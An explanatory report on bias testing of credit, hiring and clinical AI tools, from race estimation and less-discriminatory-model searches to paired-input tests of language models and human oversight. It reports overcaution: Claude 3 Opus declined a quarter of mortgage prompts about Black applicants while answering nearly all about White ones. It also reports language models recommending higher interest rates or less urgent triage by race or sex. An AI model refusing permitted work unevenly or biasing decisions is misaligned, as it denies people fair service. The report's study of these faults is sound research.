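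The products add up to 8.06 percent, so the probability that this Smith is Black is 1.34 ÷ 8.06, or 16.6 percent. Based on the surname alone, it was 22.2 percent. The address lowers the figure because Black adults are less likely than US adults overall to live in California. A real calculation uses an area of a few streets, which can change the estimate much more.

The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a racial group. The CFPB gives the example that the estimate would be less accurate if Black people named Jones preferred a certain neighbourhood more than other Black people did. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a correction by Greengard and Gelman, who used the actual combinations of surname and place in state voter files.

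To measure the errors, the CFPB tried the method on mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, where applicants had reported their race. It dropped 12 percent of the 216,798 applications, nearly all because the surname was not on the census list. For the rest, the method estimated that 7.5 percent of applicants were Black, while the true figure was 6.2 percent. The CFPB thought this was probably because census figures describe the whole population, and mortgage applicants are more often White. The method still ranked applicants well. A randomly chosen Black applicant had a higher estimated probability of being Black than a randomly chosen applicant who is not Black 95 percent of the time. The equivalent figure for American Indian and Alaska Native applicants was only 68 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

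Some testers turn the probabilities into labels, for example by counting everyone with a probability above 80 percent as Black. In the CFPB's mortgage data, this rule would have correctly labeled only 39 percent of the applicants who reported being Black, and about 11 percent of the people it labeled as Black were not Black. The CFPB preferred to use the probabilities directly, so that an applicant with a 53 percent chance of being Black counts as 0.53 of a Black applicant.

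Counting each person partly in each racial group, according to the probabilities, gives better totals but can still badly misjudge the gap in approvals between groups. Suppose two lenders each receive 1,000 applications, all from Black or White people. At each lender, 100 applicants live in a neighbourhood where each has an 80 percent chance of being Black, and 900 live in one where each has a 10 percent chance. Suppose these probabilities are exactly right.

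| | Approved in neighbourhood 1 | Approved in neighbourhood 2 | True Black approval rate | True White approval rate | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender X treats the races differently everywhere | 64 of 100 | 702 of 900 | 60% | 80% | 0.75 |
| Lender Y treats the neighbourhoods differently | 64 of 100 | 702 of 900 | 71.4% | 77.7% | 0.92 |

The tester sees the same approvals at both lenders and so must report the same result for both. Weighting each decision by probability gives a ratio of 0.92, which is right for lender Y but lets lender X pass the four-fifths rule when it should fail. Another common method fits a straight line through the neighbourhoods' approval rates and extends it to imaginary neighbourhoods that are all Black or all White. This gives 0.75, which is right for lender X and wrong for lender Y.

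Surnames can help to separate the two cases. If applicants in the same neighbourhood do worse when their surname is more common among Black people, the tester has some reason to suspect lender X. McCartan and Fisher's correction to BISG uses surnames in roughly this way. It cut the error in estimated racial differences by up to 84 percent when they tested it on party registration in North Carolina's voter file, but it may not work as well for borrowers. The correction is also valid only if surnames are unrelated to the decision except through race, which would not hold if a loan officer reacted to the name itself.

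Colorado's draft test for life insurers relies on estimates of race, and an insurer close to a threshold could pass or fail depending on the formula. A standard that accepts such estimates should therefore specify the method and require results under more than one assumption. In the EU, Article 4a of the AI Act now lets some providers use actual data on race instead.

### Correcting a model and testing it again

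When a test finds a gap, the developer can change the model and run the same records through it again. Alcarva did this in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026), using 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. The default rate within 12 months was 15.2 percent. None of the models used sensitive traits as inputs. The comparison concerned a disadvantaged group defined by both ethnicity and social position.

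In the table below, AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Model | AUC | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| After reweighing | 0.011 below its starting point | 0.85 |
| After adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

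The ratio of 0.67 belongs to the logistic regression, and Alcarva's summary of the results does not name the model behind the reweighed figure of 0.85, so the difference may not be due to reweighing alone. The debiased model has a higher AUC than the logistic regression, so it probably started as one of the more complex models. If that was the neural network, the correction raised the ratio from 0.58 to 0.84 and lowered AUC by 2.7 points. A lender that moved from the plain logistic regression to the debiased model would improve on both measures but would find refusals harder to explain.

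Reweighing makes some past borrowers count for more than others while the model learns. The usual weight is:

weight = (group's share of all borrowers × outcome's share of all borrowers) ÷ share of borrowers with both

The example lender has 1,000 people in each group, with default rates of 10 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. Each defaulter in group A gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.15 ÷ 0.05, or 1.5, and each defaulter in group B gets 0.75. After weighting, the model learns from records in which both groups appear to default at 15 percent, which brings the approval rates closer together. But if the other inputs reveal an applicant's group, the scores will tend to overstate the risk in group A and understate it in group B. Part of the improvement in the selection ratio then comes from worse calibration, which a test that reports only the ratio will not show.

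Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict the applicant's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when the prediction is correct. This can also make the first model worse at distinguishing real differences in risk.

In other experiments, too, corrections could make models fairer with little loss of performance, but the best correction differed between studies. In *An experimental study on fairness-aware machine learning for credit scoring problems*, Giang Thi Thu, Doan and colleagues (2026) found that fairness-aware models balanced accuracy and fairness better than ordinary ones on widely used credit datasets. FinRegLab's *Summary of Disparate Impact Usability Results* reports that automated searches for fairer models did better than either reweighing or dropping inputs. No single automated method was always best, and increasing fairness sometimes reduced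 performance somewhat. These results give little support to a standard that prescribes one correction for every lender.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

The last step of the US disparate-impact test is to determine whether another model would serve the lender about as well with a smaller gap. Developers can look for one by retraining their model with a different random starting point or a different sample of the records, which barely changes its accuracy but may change which people it approves.

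Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, measured how much models vary in selection rate gaps and accuracy. They used three public datasets on income, employment and mortgages, and three common types of model. For each combination of dataset and model type, they drew 3,000 records, trained 5,000 models, and repeated the exercise 45 times with new draws. The gap between groups' selection rates often differed by about 20 percentage points from the best model to the worst, while accuracy usually differed by less than five points.

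A lender could keep retraining for ever, so Hays and colleagues also worked out when it can reasonably stop. Their rule rests on a simple bound:

expected gain from one more model ≤ highest plausible chance that it beats the best so far × largest possible improvement

If the best model so far has a gap of 6 points, the next model can improve on it by at most 6 points. If the calculation shows with high confidence that the chance of any improvement is at most 3 percent, the expected gain is at most 0.18 points. A lender that has decided a gain below 0.2 points is not worth another round can stop, and it can show the calculation to a court.

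The 0.2 is hard to justify. It should reflect the cost of training one more model and the value of a smaller gap. Cost is a weak justification when models are this small, since Hays and colleagues estimated that renting computers for all of their roughly four million models would cost about $165. After around 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. Banks have far more data, which makes each model more expensive to train and probably makes the models more alike, so the researchers do not expect their figures to apply directly to banks.

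The guarantee also covers only one fixed training procedure, so a lender that retrains the same scorecard 60 times does not learn whether different inputs would have helped more.

*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method that searches all linear models, which add up weighted inputs as a scorecard does, and either finds a fairer one or proves that none exists. To qualify, an alternative must refuse no larger a share of good borrowers than the current model and approve no larger a share of defaulters. The alternative discussed under the lending rules would not qualify because it made 3 more bad loans, even though it also made 27 more good ones. The proof covers only linear models, so a lender could correctly certify that no fairer scorecard exists when a fairer decision tree does.

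### Why data alone cannot settle the question

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that no test on existing records can settle whether a proposed less discriminatory alternative is genuine. For example, a claimant could offer a court a rule that approves only those who repaid among the old cases and everyone among the recent applicants. The rule makes no mistakes on the old data and produces no gap in approval rates between groups on the new data, but no lender could use it. More realistic models differ from this rule only in degree, because a flexible enough model can memorise whatever records it learns from.

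Developers normally guard against this by testing on records they did not use to build the model. In a lawsuit no such records remain, because both sides have already examined them all. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the court has to judge whether, on future applicants, the alternative can reasonably be expected to be as accurate as the original and significantly less unequal. A simple model usually deserves more trust than a complicated one that scores slightly better.

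Timing creates another difficulty. Suppose a lender has two models that look identical before launch, picks one arbitrarily, and learns a year later that the other would have produced a smaller gap. A court that uses the new data blames the lender for something nobody could have known, but if the court ignores the data, the lender may go on using the worse model. Laufer and colleagues do not resolve this. A sensible compromise might be to judge past conduct on the old data but require the lender to switch models from now on.

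A lender may reply that unequal default rates make some gap in approvals unavoidable. Laufer and colleagues calculated when this is true. They score a tool by the share of good borrowers it approves minus a weighted share of the defaulters it approves. The example lender approves 1,520 of 1,700 good borrowers and 120 of 300 defaulters, so with equal weights it scores 0.89 − 0.40, or 0.49. A perfect tool would score 1 and approve 900 people in group A and 800 in group B. Refusing 100 good borrowers in group A would equalise those numbers with the smallest loss of score, 100 ÷ 1,700, or about 0.06. So for any tool that scores 0.94 or less, some set of decisions would score at least as high with no gap.

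The lender's defence therefore fails in almost any realistic case. But the claimant is also unlikely to find those decisions, because picking them may require knowing in advance who will repay. Bell and colleagues' search for acceptable selections had the same weakness.

A more basic obstacle is that claimants usually begin without the lender's trained model or much of the data behind it. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) points out that the straightforward ways of finding an alternative need one or the other, and looks for ways to test for an alternative without either.

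### Models that look fair only in the test

Developers who search through many models can also easily mislead themselves about the size of the gap. Suppose a developer trains 20 models that all have a true gap of 10 points, and tests each one on a separate sample of about 350 applicants from each group. Chance will move the measured gaps by around 3 points in either direction. The smallest of the 20 measured gaps will be about 4 points on average. The developer will choose that model and report a gap of 4 points, although its true gap is the same as the others'.

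In *D-Hacking* (2024), Black, Gillis and Hall named this problem after p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result. Using Boston mortgage records, they trained four types of model to reduce the gap between men and women, and repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets.

| Model type | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap in the division that flattered logistic regression |
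|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Logistic regression was clearly the least fair model on average, but someone who saw only that one division of the data would have chosen it as the fairest. Its accuracy was normal, so nothing else would have raised suspicion. On a smaller German dataset, a model with an average gap of 9.2 percent had a gap of just 0.8 percent in its most favorable division.

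Models can also become less fair when the applicants change. Black and colleagues trained models on data from one part of Boston and tested them on data from another. The logistic regression's fairness gap grew from 8.7 to 30.6 percent, while its accuracy rose. A lender that monitored only accuracy after opening a branch across town would have missed the wider gap.

Black and colleagues want developers to register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. A standard could easily require both. Requiring developers to report the average and range of results over several divisions of the records, instead of one figure, would have exposed the Boston model immediately. A final test on records that nobody used to choose the model would remove most of the effect of luck on the developer's results.

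With that precaution, a search done in good faith can reduce the gap. Laufer and colleagues trained groups of up to 100 models, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of records, and measured its gap on another. On a public dataset where the task was to predict high incomes, the gap shrank by about 4.5 percentage points for decision trees and 1 point for random forests. The random forests also became slightly better at the task. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the original gap was tiny, the search made no significant difference.

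The chosen model was often not the fairest of the 100 on the final records. For random forests on the income data, it was the fairest only 30 to 37 percent of the time. A lender that searches in good faith will therefore regularly reject a model that later turns out to be fairer than the one it kept. It would be a mistake to hold this against the lender, as some scholars would, because a lender could avoid the risk by never searching.

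### How many cases a subgroup needs

Small groups limit every test on records, and the limit is severe for rare illnesses. Suppose a hospital tool catches about 80 percent of cases of some condition, and a tester wants to know the figure for one subgroup to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. The standard formula is:

cases needed = 1.96² × 0.8 × (1 − 0.8) ÷ 0.05² = 246

The test needs about 246 people in the subgroup who have the condition. If the subgroup makes up 5 percent of patients and the condition affects 2 percent of them, only one patient in 1,000 qualifies, so the tester needs the records of about 246,000 patients. Many hospitals would take years to see that many.

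Comparing two groups takes more data. If the tool catches 80 percent of cases in one group and 75 percent in the other, a tester needs roughly 1,100 cases in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Finding that many cases in the smaller group would take records from about 1.1 million patients overall. A subgroup that combines traits, such as Black women over 75, might be 1 percent of patients, and just estimating its catch rate to within 5 points would take records from over 1.2 million patients.

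False alarms are much easier to study, because nearly everyone is free of the condition. If the tool wrongly flags about 20 percent of healthy people, measuring that rate with the same precision also takes 246 people, but they can be any members of the subgroup without the condition, so the records of about 5,000 patients are enough. A developer can therefore publish precise false-alarm rates for a dozen subgroups and still know almost nothing about how often the tool misses illness in any of them, so a standard should not let developers choose which of the two error rates to report.

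Hospitals that pool their lists of sepsis patients need only 246 from the subgroup, regardless of how many other patients they treated. But the hospitals may use different equipment or diagnose differently, and an average over all of them may not show that the tool works badly at one.

When a group is small, the size-adaptive tests that Ferrara recommends switch to a Bayesian method, which works better with few cases. They also identify a "no-power zone", where no realistic result could count as evidence of unfairness. Reporting that a subgroup falls in that zone would be more informative than omitting the subgroup.

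### The applicants nobody lent to

The measures section assumed that we knew which refused applicants would have repaid, but a lender's records don't include this, however many applicants it has. The lender's records for group B show 680 borrowers who repaid, 80 who defaulted and 240 refusals with no outcome. The lender wrongly refused nobody if all 240 would have defaulted, and 240 of 920 creditworthy people, or 26 percent, if all 240 would have repaid. The true rate of 15 percent is within this range, but the lender can't narrow the range from its records without further assumptions. For group A, the range is 0 to 12.5 percent, so the lender can't tell from its records which group it treats worse.

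Most tests that compare error rates on loan records cover only approved borrowers, which can hide the bias a tester is looking for. If a lender approves only the most obviously safe members of one group, its records for that group will look excellent.

The most reliable remedy is to lend to some refused applicants at random, which is how Kozodoi and colleagues got their rare sample. Suppose the example lender approves a random tenth of the applicants it would have refused. It makes 24 extra loans in group B, and 12 are not repaid. It can then estimate that about half of the refused applicants in group B would have repaid, give or take 20 percentage points. The range for wrongful refusals narrows from 0–26 percent to about 10–20 percent.

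Twelve bad loans are a small cost to a bank, which recovers some of the money. But defaulting also harms the borrowers by damaging their credit records. Small loans and gentle collection would reduce the harm. A lender could also look up whether refused applicants got credit elsewhere and repaid it. That costs less but provides little information about people whom every lender refused.

If a standard limits wrongful refusals but does not say how to estimate them, lenders may choose an assumption that suits them. The standard could instead require lenders to report the whole range, as above, and state any assumptions they used to narrow it.

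### When the record shows the wrong outcome

An outcome can also mislead even when every record includes it. The best-known case is the hospital tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019, and their method is worth copying. The tool predicted medical spending about equally well for Black and White patients, so it would have passed an ordinary test. The researchers therefore used illness as a second outcome and compared how ill Black and White patients were at each score.

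A count of chronic conditions alone might have been a poor guide to health, so the researchers also looked at measurements such as blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function. Black patients were sicker at the same score by these measures too.

The researchers then kept the same inputs and trained new models to predict other outcomes, a step that most bias tests leave out. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, and predicting only avoidable costs, such as those from emergency visits, raised it by less. The researchers did not have to add race to the model or set a different cut-off for each group. Reweighing the records or retraining the tool 60 times would have left the main fault in place, because the tool would still have predicted spending.

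A standard could require data on at least one outcome besides the one the tool predicts, and a comparison of that outcome between groups at equal scores. If a lender's tool predicts late payment, for example, the second outcome might be whether the borrower eventually paid in full.

The second outcome can also be biased. Patients who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so a count of recorded conditions probably still understates illness in a group with poor access to care. Laboratory results are harder to distort, but they exist only for patients who were tested. Credit records have similar faults. If a bank's staff more readily let White borrowers postpone a payment, fewer of them will appear as defaulters, and a tool trained on these records will overestimate their reliability.

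The earlier example of a sepsis alert shows how large the effect could be. The alert caught 65 of 100 recorded cases among Black patients. Suppose doctors overlooked another 20 cases in that group and none among White patients, and the alert also missed those 20. It would then have caught 65 of 120 cases, or 54 percent, and the real gap with White patients would be 26 points instead of 15. More records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error. To find the overlooked cases, the hospital could have doctors reread a random sample of charts from patients who triggered no alert, without seeing the patients' race, and count the cases that the original staff missed.

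## Experiments that change only the person's group

Tests on records depend on outcomes that may be missing or wrong. A tester can avoid both problems with a paired-input test, which checks whether the tool would have answered differently if the same person had belonged to another group. The tester gives the tool two cases that differ only in the person's stated or implied group and compares the answers, without needing to know who later repaid or who was really ill.

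The method is much older than AI. Fair-housing groups have long sent out pairs of testers, one Black and one White with matching finances, to ask about the same home. Bertrand and Mullainathan later sent employers résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name. Employers called back applicants with White-sounding names more often than those with Black-sounding names. Such experiments are slow, and no two human testers behave exactly alike.

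Language models, which read and write ordinary text, made the test cheap. A tester can change one word in an application and send it again, and the earlier version doesn't affect the model's new answer. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, paid $14.68 for about 37,000 answers from commercial services.

The test also reveals more about a language model than about a scorecard. A scorecard with no field for race gives both versions the same points, but a language model that is given the whole application can be influenced by the name, the address and the way the person writes.

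### One loan and one patient

The loan example below follows the format used in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024). The patient example is one of Young and Matthews' cases.

| | Loan applicant | Emergency patient |
|---|---|---|
| Same in both versions | A 30-year mortgage, a credit score of 640, and the same income, debts, property value and state | Age 38, three hours of sudden pain in the left side, vomiting, pacing, a pulse of 104, blood in the urine |
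| First version | White | White man |
| Second version | Black | Black man |
| What the model returns | Approval or refusal, and an interest rate | Pain from 0 to 10, and a type of painkiller |

For each case, the tester subtracts the first answer from the second. Then:

average difference = sum of the differences ÷ number of cases

standard error = standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of cases)

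95% confidence interval = average difference ± 1.96 × standard error

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, ran 1,500 such pairs of mortgage applications through Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small Google model. The model approved 12 applicants only under a typically White name and 10 only under a typically Black name, and made the same decision in the other 1,478 pairs. The average difference in approval rates (Black minus White) is −2 ÷ 1,500, or −0.13 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.31 points. The 95% interval runs from about −0.75 to +0.48 points, so any gap in either direction is probably small.

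If the tester had treated the two versions as separate groups of 1,500 people, the margin of error would have been about 3.2 points instead of 0.6. Pairing reduces the margin of error because both versions have the same income and credit score, so differences between applicants cancel out.

Many models also change their answers when the case stays the same. A tester can measure this noise by sending the same case twice. In Young and Matthews' experiment on pain, changing the person's identity typically changed the answer only about half a percentage point more often than repeating the same case did.

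The comparison with noise is easy to get wrong. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier draft mistakenly compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the gap between two repeats. By chance alone, the range of six results is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so a perfectly fair model would have seemed biased.

### Results for mortgages

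Anthropic's *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) was an early experiment of this kind. It tested Claude 2.0, which is now of historical interest only. It found that the model favoured some groups and disfavoured others in some settings, and that careful instructions greatly reduced both effects.

Bowen and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on mortgage applications. They took 1,000 real applications from 2022 and varied each one across every combination of two races and three credit scores, which made 6,000 prompts. They also tested other ways of signalling race and two instructions meant to prevent bias.

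| How the prompt signalled race | Approval gap against Black applicants | Extra interest for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| Typical name | 1.3 points | 0.10 points |
| City with many or few Black residents | Not significant | 0.06 points |
| Stated race, with an instruction to "use no bias" | None detected | 0.14 points |
| Stated race, with an instruction to obey fair-lending law | About 70% smaller than without it | About 30% smaller than without it |

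The 8.5-point gap had a standard error of 0.5 points, so chance cannot explain it. Stating that an applicant was Black lowered the chance of approval about as much as taking 120 points off a White applicant's credit score. The gap was wider for riskier applicants, at 13.3 points for those with credit scores of about 654. In a separate sample of real loans, Bowen and colleagues found no significant difference in how often Black and White borrowers fell behind on payments, so there was no apparent business reason to charge Black applicants more.

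All eight models in the experiment recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, but the researchers ran it in April 2024, and those models are now old. Tripathy and Buckmann found no gap in Gemma-3-12B or in two other small models, from Meta and Alibaba. Their result doesn't prove that the problem has gone away, because they used names instead of stating race, and names had produced much smaller gaps than stated race in GPT-4 Turbo.

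### Results for emergency patients

In 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, published a much larger experiment in health care. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Some LGBTQIA+ groups got recommendations for mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as others. The models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients.

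Some of these differences meant more care for disadvantaged groups. More care isn't always better, since an unnecessary procedure carries risks and an unwarranted psychiatric referral can be insulting. A tester therefore has to decide whether more care or less care counts as harm before calling a difference a disadvantage.

Newer models have not always done better. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over the older GPT-4o. In May 2026, *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied the same benchmark to OpenEvidence, a tool that tens of thousands of US doctors use daily. The tool's advice on triage, tests and treatment was consistent across groups, but its advice on mental health screening differed sharply. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations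 in multimodal large language models*, adding a patient's demographic details to dental cases changed 9 percent of GPT-5.4's treatment plans and 2 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. To tell whether those changes reflect bias, the rates would need to be compared with how often each model changes its plan when the same prompt is repeated.

Young and Matthews' pain experiment, from November 2026, is the most careful of the recent tests and found almost no differences by race or sex. It covered 17 models, including Beam, an open model released the month before. In the main part, the models assessed 50 cases written by a clinician, with each patient presented as one of eight combinations of race and sex. None of the study's 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for their number. Six remained significant under a weaker correction within a single model, and all six favoured Black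 patients. On the ten-point pain scale, 237 of the 238 differences in the clinician's cases were demonstrably smaller than a quarter of a point.

The evidence on opioids was weaker because, for 9 of the 238 comparisons, the data could not rule out a gap of more than 10 percentage points in how often a model offered the drug. The commercial models were also small or fairly old, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the experiment is weak evidence about the strongest models of December 2026.

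The results may conflict largely because the researchers asked different questions. Young and Matthews asked about race, sex and pain, while the widest gaps in Omar's work involved sexuality and mental health. A hospital should test the decisions it plans to use the model for, with the labels that appear in its own notes.

The choice of model affected the answers much more than the patient's race or sex did. For the same White male patients, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6 percent of its answers and another in 93 percent.

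### Telling the model to ignore the group

In Bowen and colleagues' experiment, an instruction such as "use no bias" removed the approval gap. Such an instruction is easy to add, but it also lowered the interest rates recommended for White applicants by 0.11 points, so a lender that added it would have to recheck its pricing. The reference to fair-lending law, which a compliance department might prefer, worked less well.

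In triage, telling a model to ignore demographics could even make bias worse. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) took 9,346 emergency cases based on real hospital records, switched each patient's sex and first name, and had five models assign an urgency level from 1 to 5. It tested three prompts: a plain one, one that told the model not to let demographics influence its judgement, and one that left out the patient's name, age and sex.

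The ratio in the table is the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level, divided by the number in which the man did.

| Model | Changed answers, plain prompt | Ratio | Changed answers, told to ignore demographics | Ratio | Changed answers, details removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 11.7% | 1.10 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.3% | 2.12 | 11.9% |
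| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 38.1% | 0.80 | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 34.3% | 1.05 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 48.9% | 0.96 | 63.5% |

The instruction reduced Gemini's tendency to rate women as less urgent but barely changed DeepSeek's. The share of changed answers roughly tripled or more for GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral. Some of that increase may be noise, because the researchers measured variation across repeated runs only for Gemini.

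The last column roughly shows the noise in the other models. Without the name, age and sex, the two versions of a case should be identical, yet Nemotron still changed its answer in 63.5 percent of pairs, so its high figure under the plain prompt probably has little to do with sex. DeepSeek changed its answers equally often with and without these details, but when the details were included, the changes went against women twice as often as against men.

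Removing the details worked very well for Gemini, and its urgency levels matched the hospital's almost as closely as before. But a hospital usually cannot hide a patient's age from a triage tool, because age affects risk.

A model that passes a bias test with one prompt may fail it with another. Morla and colleagues cite a hiring study by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions against bias worked in simple prompts but failed once the prompts contained realistic detail. Tripathy and Buckmann found that Gemma-3-12B still encoded the applicant's race internally while treating both names alike, and that new instructions that never mentioned race could produce a large gap between the names. A lender that rewrites its prompt after a successful test therefore needs to repeat the test.

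### Objections to changing a label

Sex is sometimes medically relevant. A young woman with sudden lower abdominal pain may have an ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal, so a tool that gave her the same advice as a man could be dangerous. Young and Matthews left 22 such cases out of their triage pairs, including those related to pregnancy or the prostate, but other cases are less clear. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, graders judged that the answers should be the same for 91 percent of the pairs, so a difference might be right in some of the others. Clinicians should identify these cases before anyone sees the model's answers, because afterwards it is tempting to find a medical reason for any gap. Justified differences are much less of a concern in US lending, where Regulation B forbids lenders to use race or sex in a credit score.

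Names suggest class as well as race, so a model that treats two names differently could be responding to either. Morla and colleagues checked how people perceived the names they used and found that perceived social status closely followed perceived race. An individual name can also have its own effect. In Young and Matthews' pain experiment, one model rated pain slightly lower for "Greg Baker" than for any of the other 15 names. The second White man, "Todd Walsh", got ratings much like everyone else's, but if "Greg Baker" had been the only White man in the test, the model would have seemed to favour every other group.

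Testers can signal class without using a name. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had AI models rewrite 1,000 complaints about US financial companies in 36 styles that suggested different ages, places, levels of education and social status. Three AI systems then decided what each complainant should get. Styles that suggested an older, better-educated or higher-status writer did slightly better, but no gap in the rate of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. Even so, two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time, so phrasing could affect whether a person was paid even though the average gaps were small.

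Rewriting also makes it harder to keep everything else the same. Two independent AI checkers flagged important factual changes in 3.3 and 11.7 percent of the rewrites they examined. Using a race label instead avoids this problem but is less realistic.

A model may also respond to an obvious label as though it were being tested. Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every mortgage prompt about a White applicant but only 74 percent of those about a Black applicant, and sometimes responded that race should play no part in the decision. A tester who counts only completed answers would miss this difference, though unanswered prompts could mean delays for real applicants. Indicating the person's group through ordinary documents, such as with a name at the top of an application, makes the test harder to recognise.

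Finally, a tool can pass a paired-input test perfectly and still produce very unequal results. For example, the sepsis alert described earlier would pass because it has no field for race.

Conversely, DeepSeek-V3.1 disadvantaged women twice as often as men in the triage pairs, yet the shares of women and men it rated as urgent differed by only 2.4 points, within the study's limit of 5. Paired-input tests and tests on records detect different faults, so a language model that helps make decisions about loans or patients needs both.

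### What a requirement should specify

Regulators seldom ask for paired-input tests by name. The HHS Office for Civil Rights mentions one only as a possible step in its January 2025 letter. Morla and colleagues link their lending test to Regulation B, and the link still holds after the 2026 amendments because the test is designed to detect disparate treatment. They see no direct US equivalent of Regulation B for triage, although the HHS civil-rights rule would apply.

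A requirement for a lender that uses a language model might read:

> Before launch, and after any change to the model, its instructions or its settings, the lender shall run 8,000 past applications through the complete system with names typical of each group, using at least ten names per group. It shall also run each application twice unchanged. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average difference in approval rates shall lie within one percentage point of zero. The lender shall report how often decisions changed in each comparison and how often the system gave no answer.

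If decisions change in 5 percent of pairs, testing 8,000 applications gives a margin of error of about half a percentage point, so a fair system should normally stay within the one-point limit. That limit is a judgement, like the 0.8 threshold in the four-fifths rule.

The requirement covers the complete system because the same model can behave differently in different software. Young and Matthews ran one Google model both on their own computer and through a commercial service. The model recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often through the service.

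The tester should also change a fact that ought to affect the decision, such as the credit score, to check that the system responds to the case. In an early version of the pain experiment, the case included the patient's own pain rating, and the models repeated it in 61 to 100 percent of their answers. Those answers could not reveal bias because they involved no assessment of the patient's pain.

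A hospital that gives scarce places to the highest-ranked patients should measure how often changing a patient's group label moves them into or out of the programme. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a test of hiring software, changing candidates' identities barely affected their scores but moved them several positions in the ranking on average. A limit on score differences would have missed this change in ranking.

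## Experiments with the people who use or oversee a tool

The tests described so far examine a tool by itself, but in many banks and hospitals a person makes the final decision. Lawmakers often count on that person to catch biased recommendations. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to reduce risks to fundamental rights, and Colorado's SB 26-189 relies partly on human review. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, lists correcting AI bias as one of three links between human oversight and fairness.

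For a loan officer to be a reliable check on a credit tool, three things have to be true:

1. She notices when a recommendation is wrong.
2. She has the information and authority to correct it.
3. She is less biased than the tool, so her changes make the decisions fairer overall.

Researchers have tested all three, often by giving people bad advice on purpose.

### Noticing bad advice

In a 2023 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two cases alone and six with advice from an AI model, which the researchers had deliberately biased in three of the six. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced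 the model.

| Advice | Accuracy compared with no advice (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 2.9 points higher |
| Ordinary model with explanation | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased model | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased model with explanation | 9.1 points lower |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations revealed the model's bias by showing that it relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The explanations restored only about 2 points of the accuracy clinicians had lost, and that gain could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit remains possible.

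Explanations of this kind may do little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with an AI prediction. It was 88.5 percent when they also had an explanation, but that further gain was not statistically significant.

Language models can offer a different kind of explanation by citing sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, read an AI answer with its citations, and then keep or change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians who thought none of the citations supported the wrong answer kept their own in 23 of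 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 for those who thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so physicians who already doubted themselves may have been more likely to think a citation supported the AI's answer.

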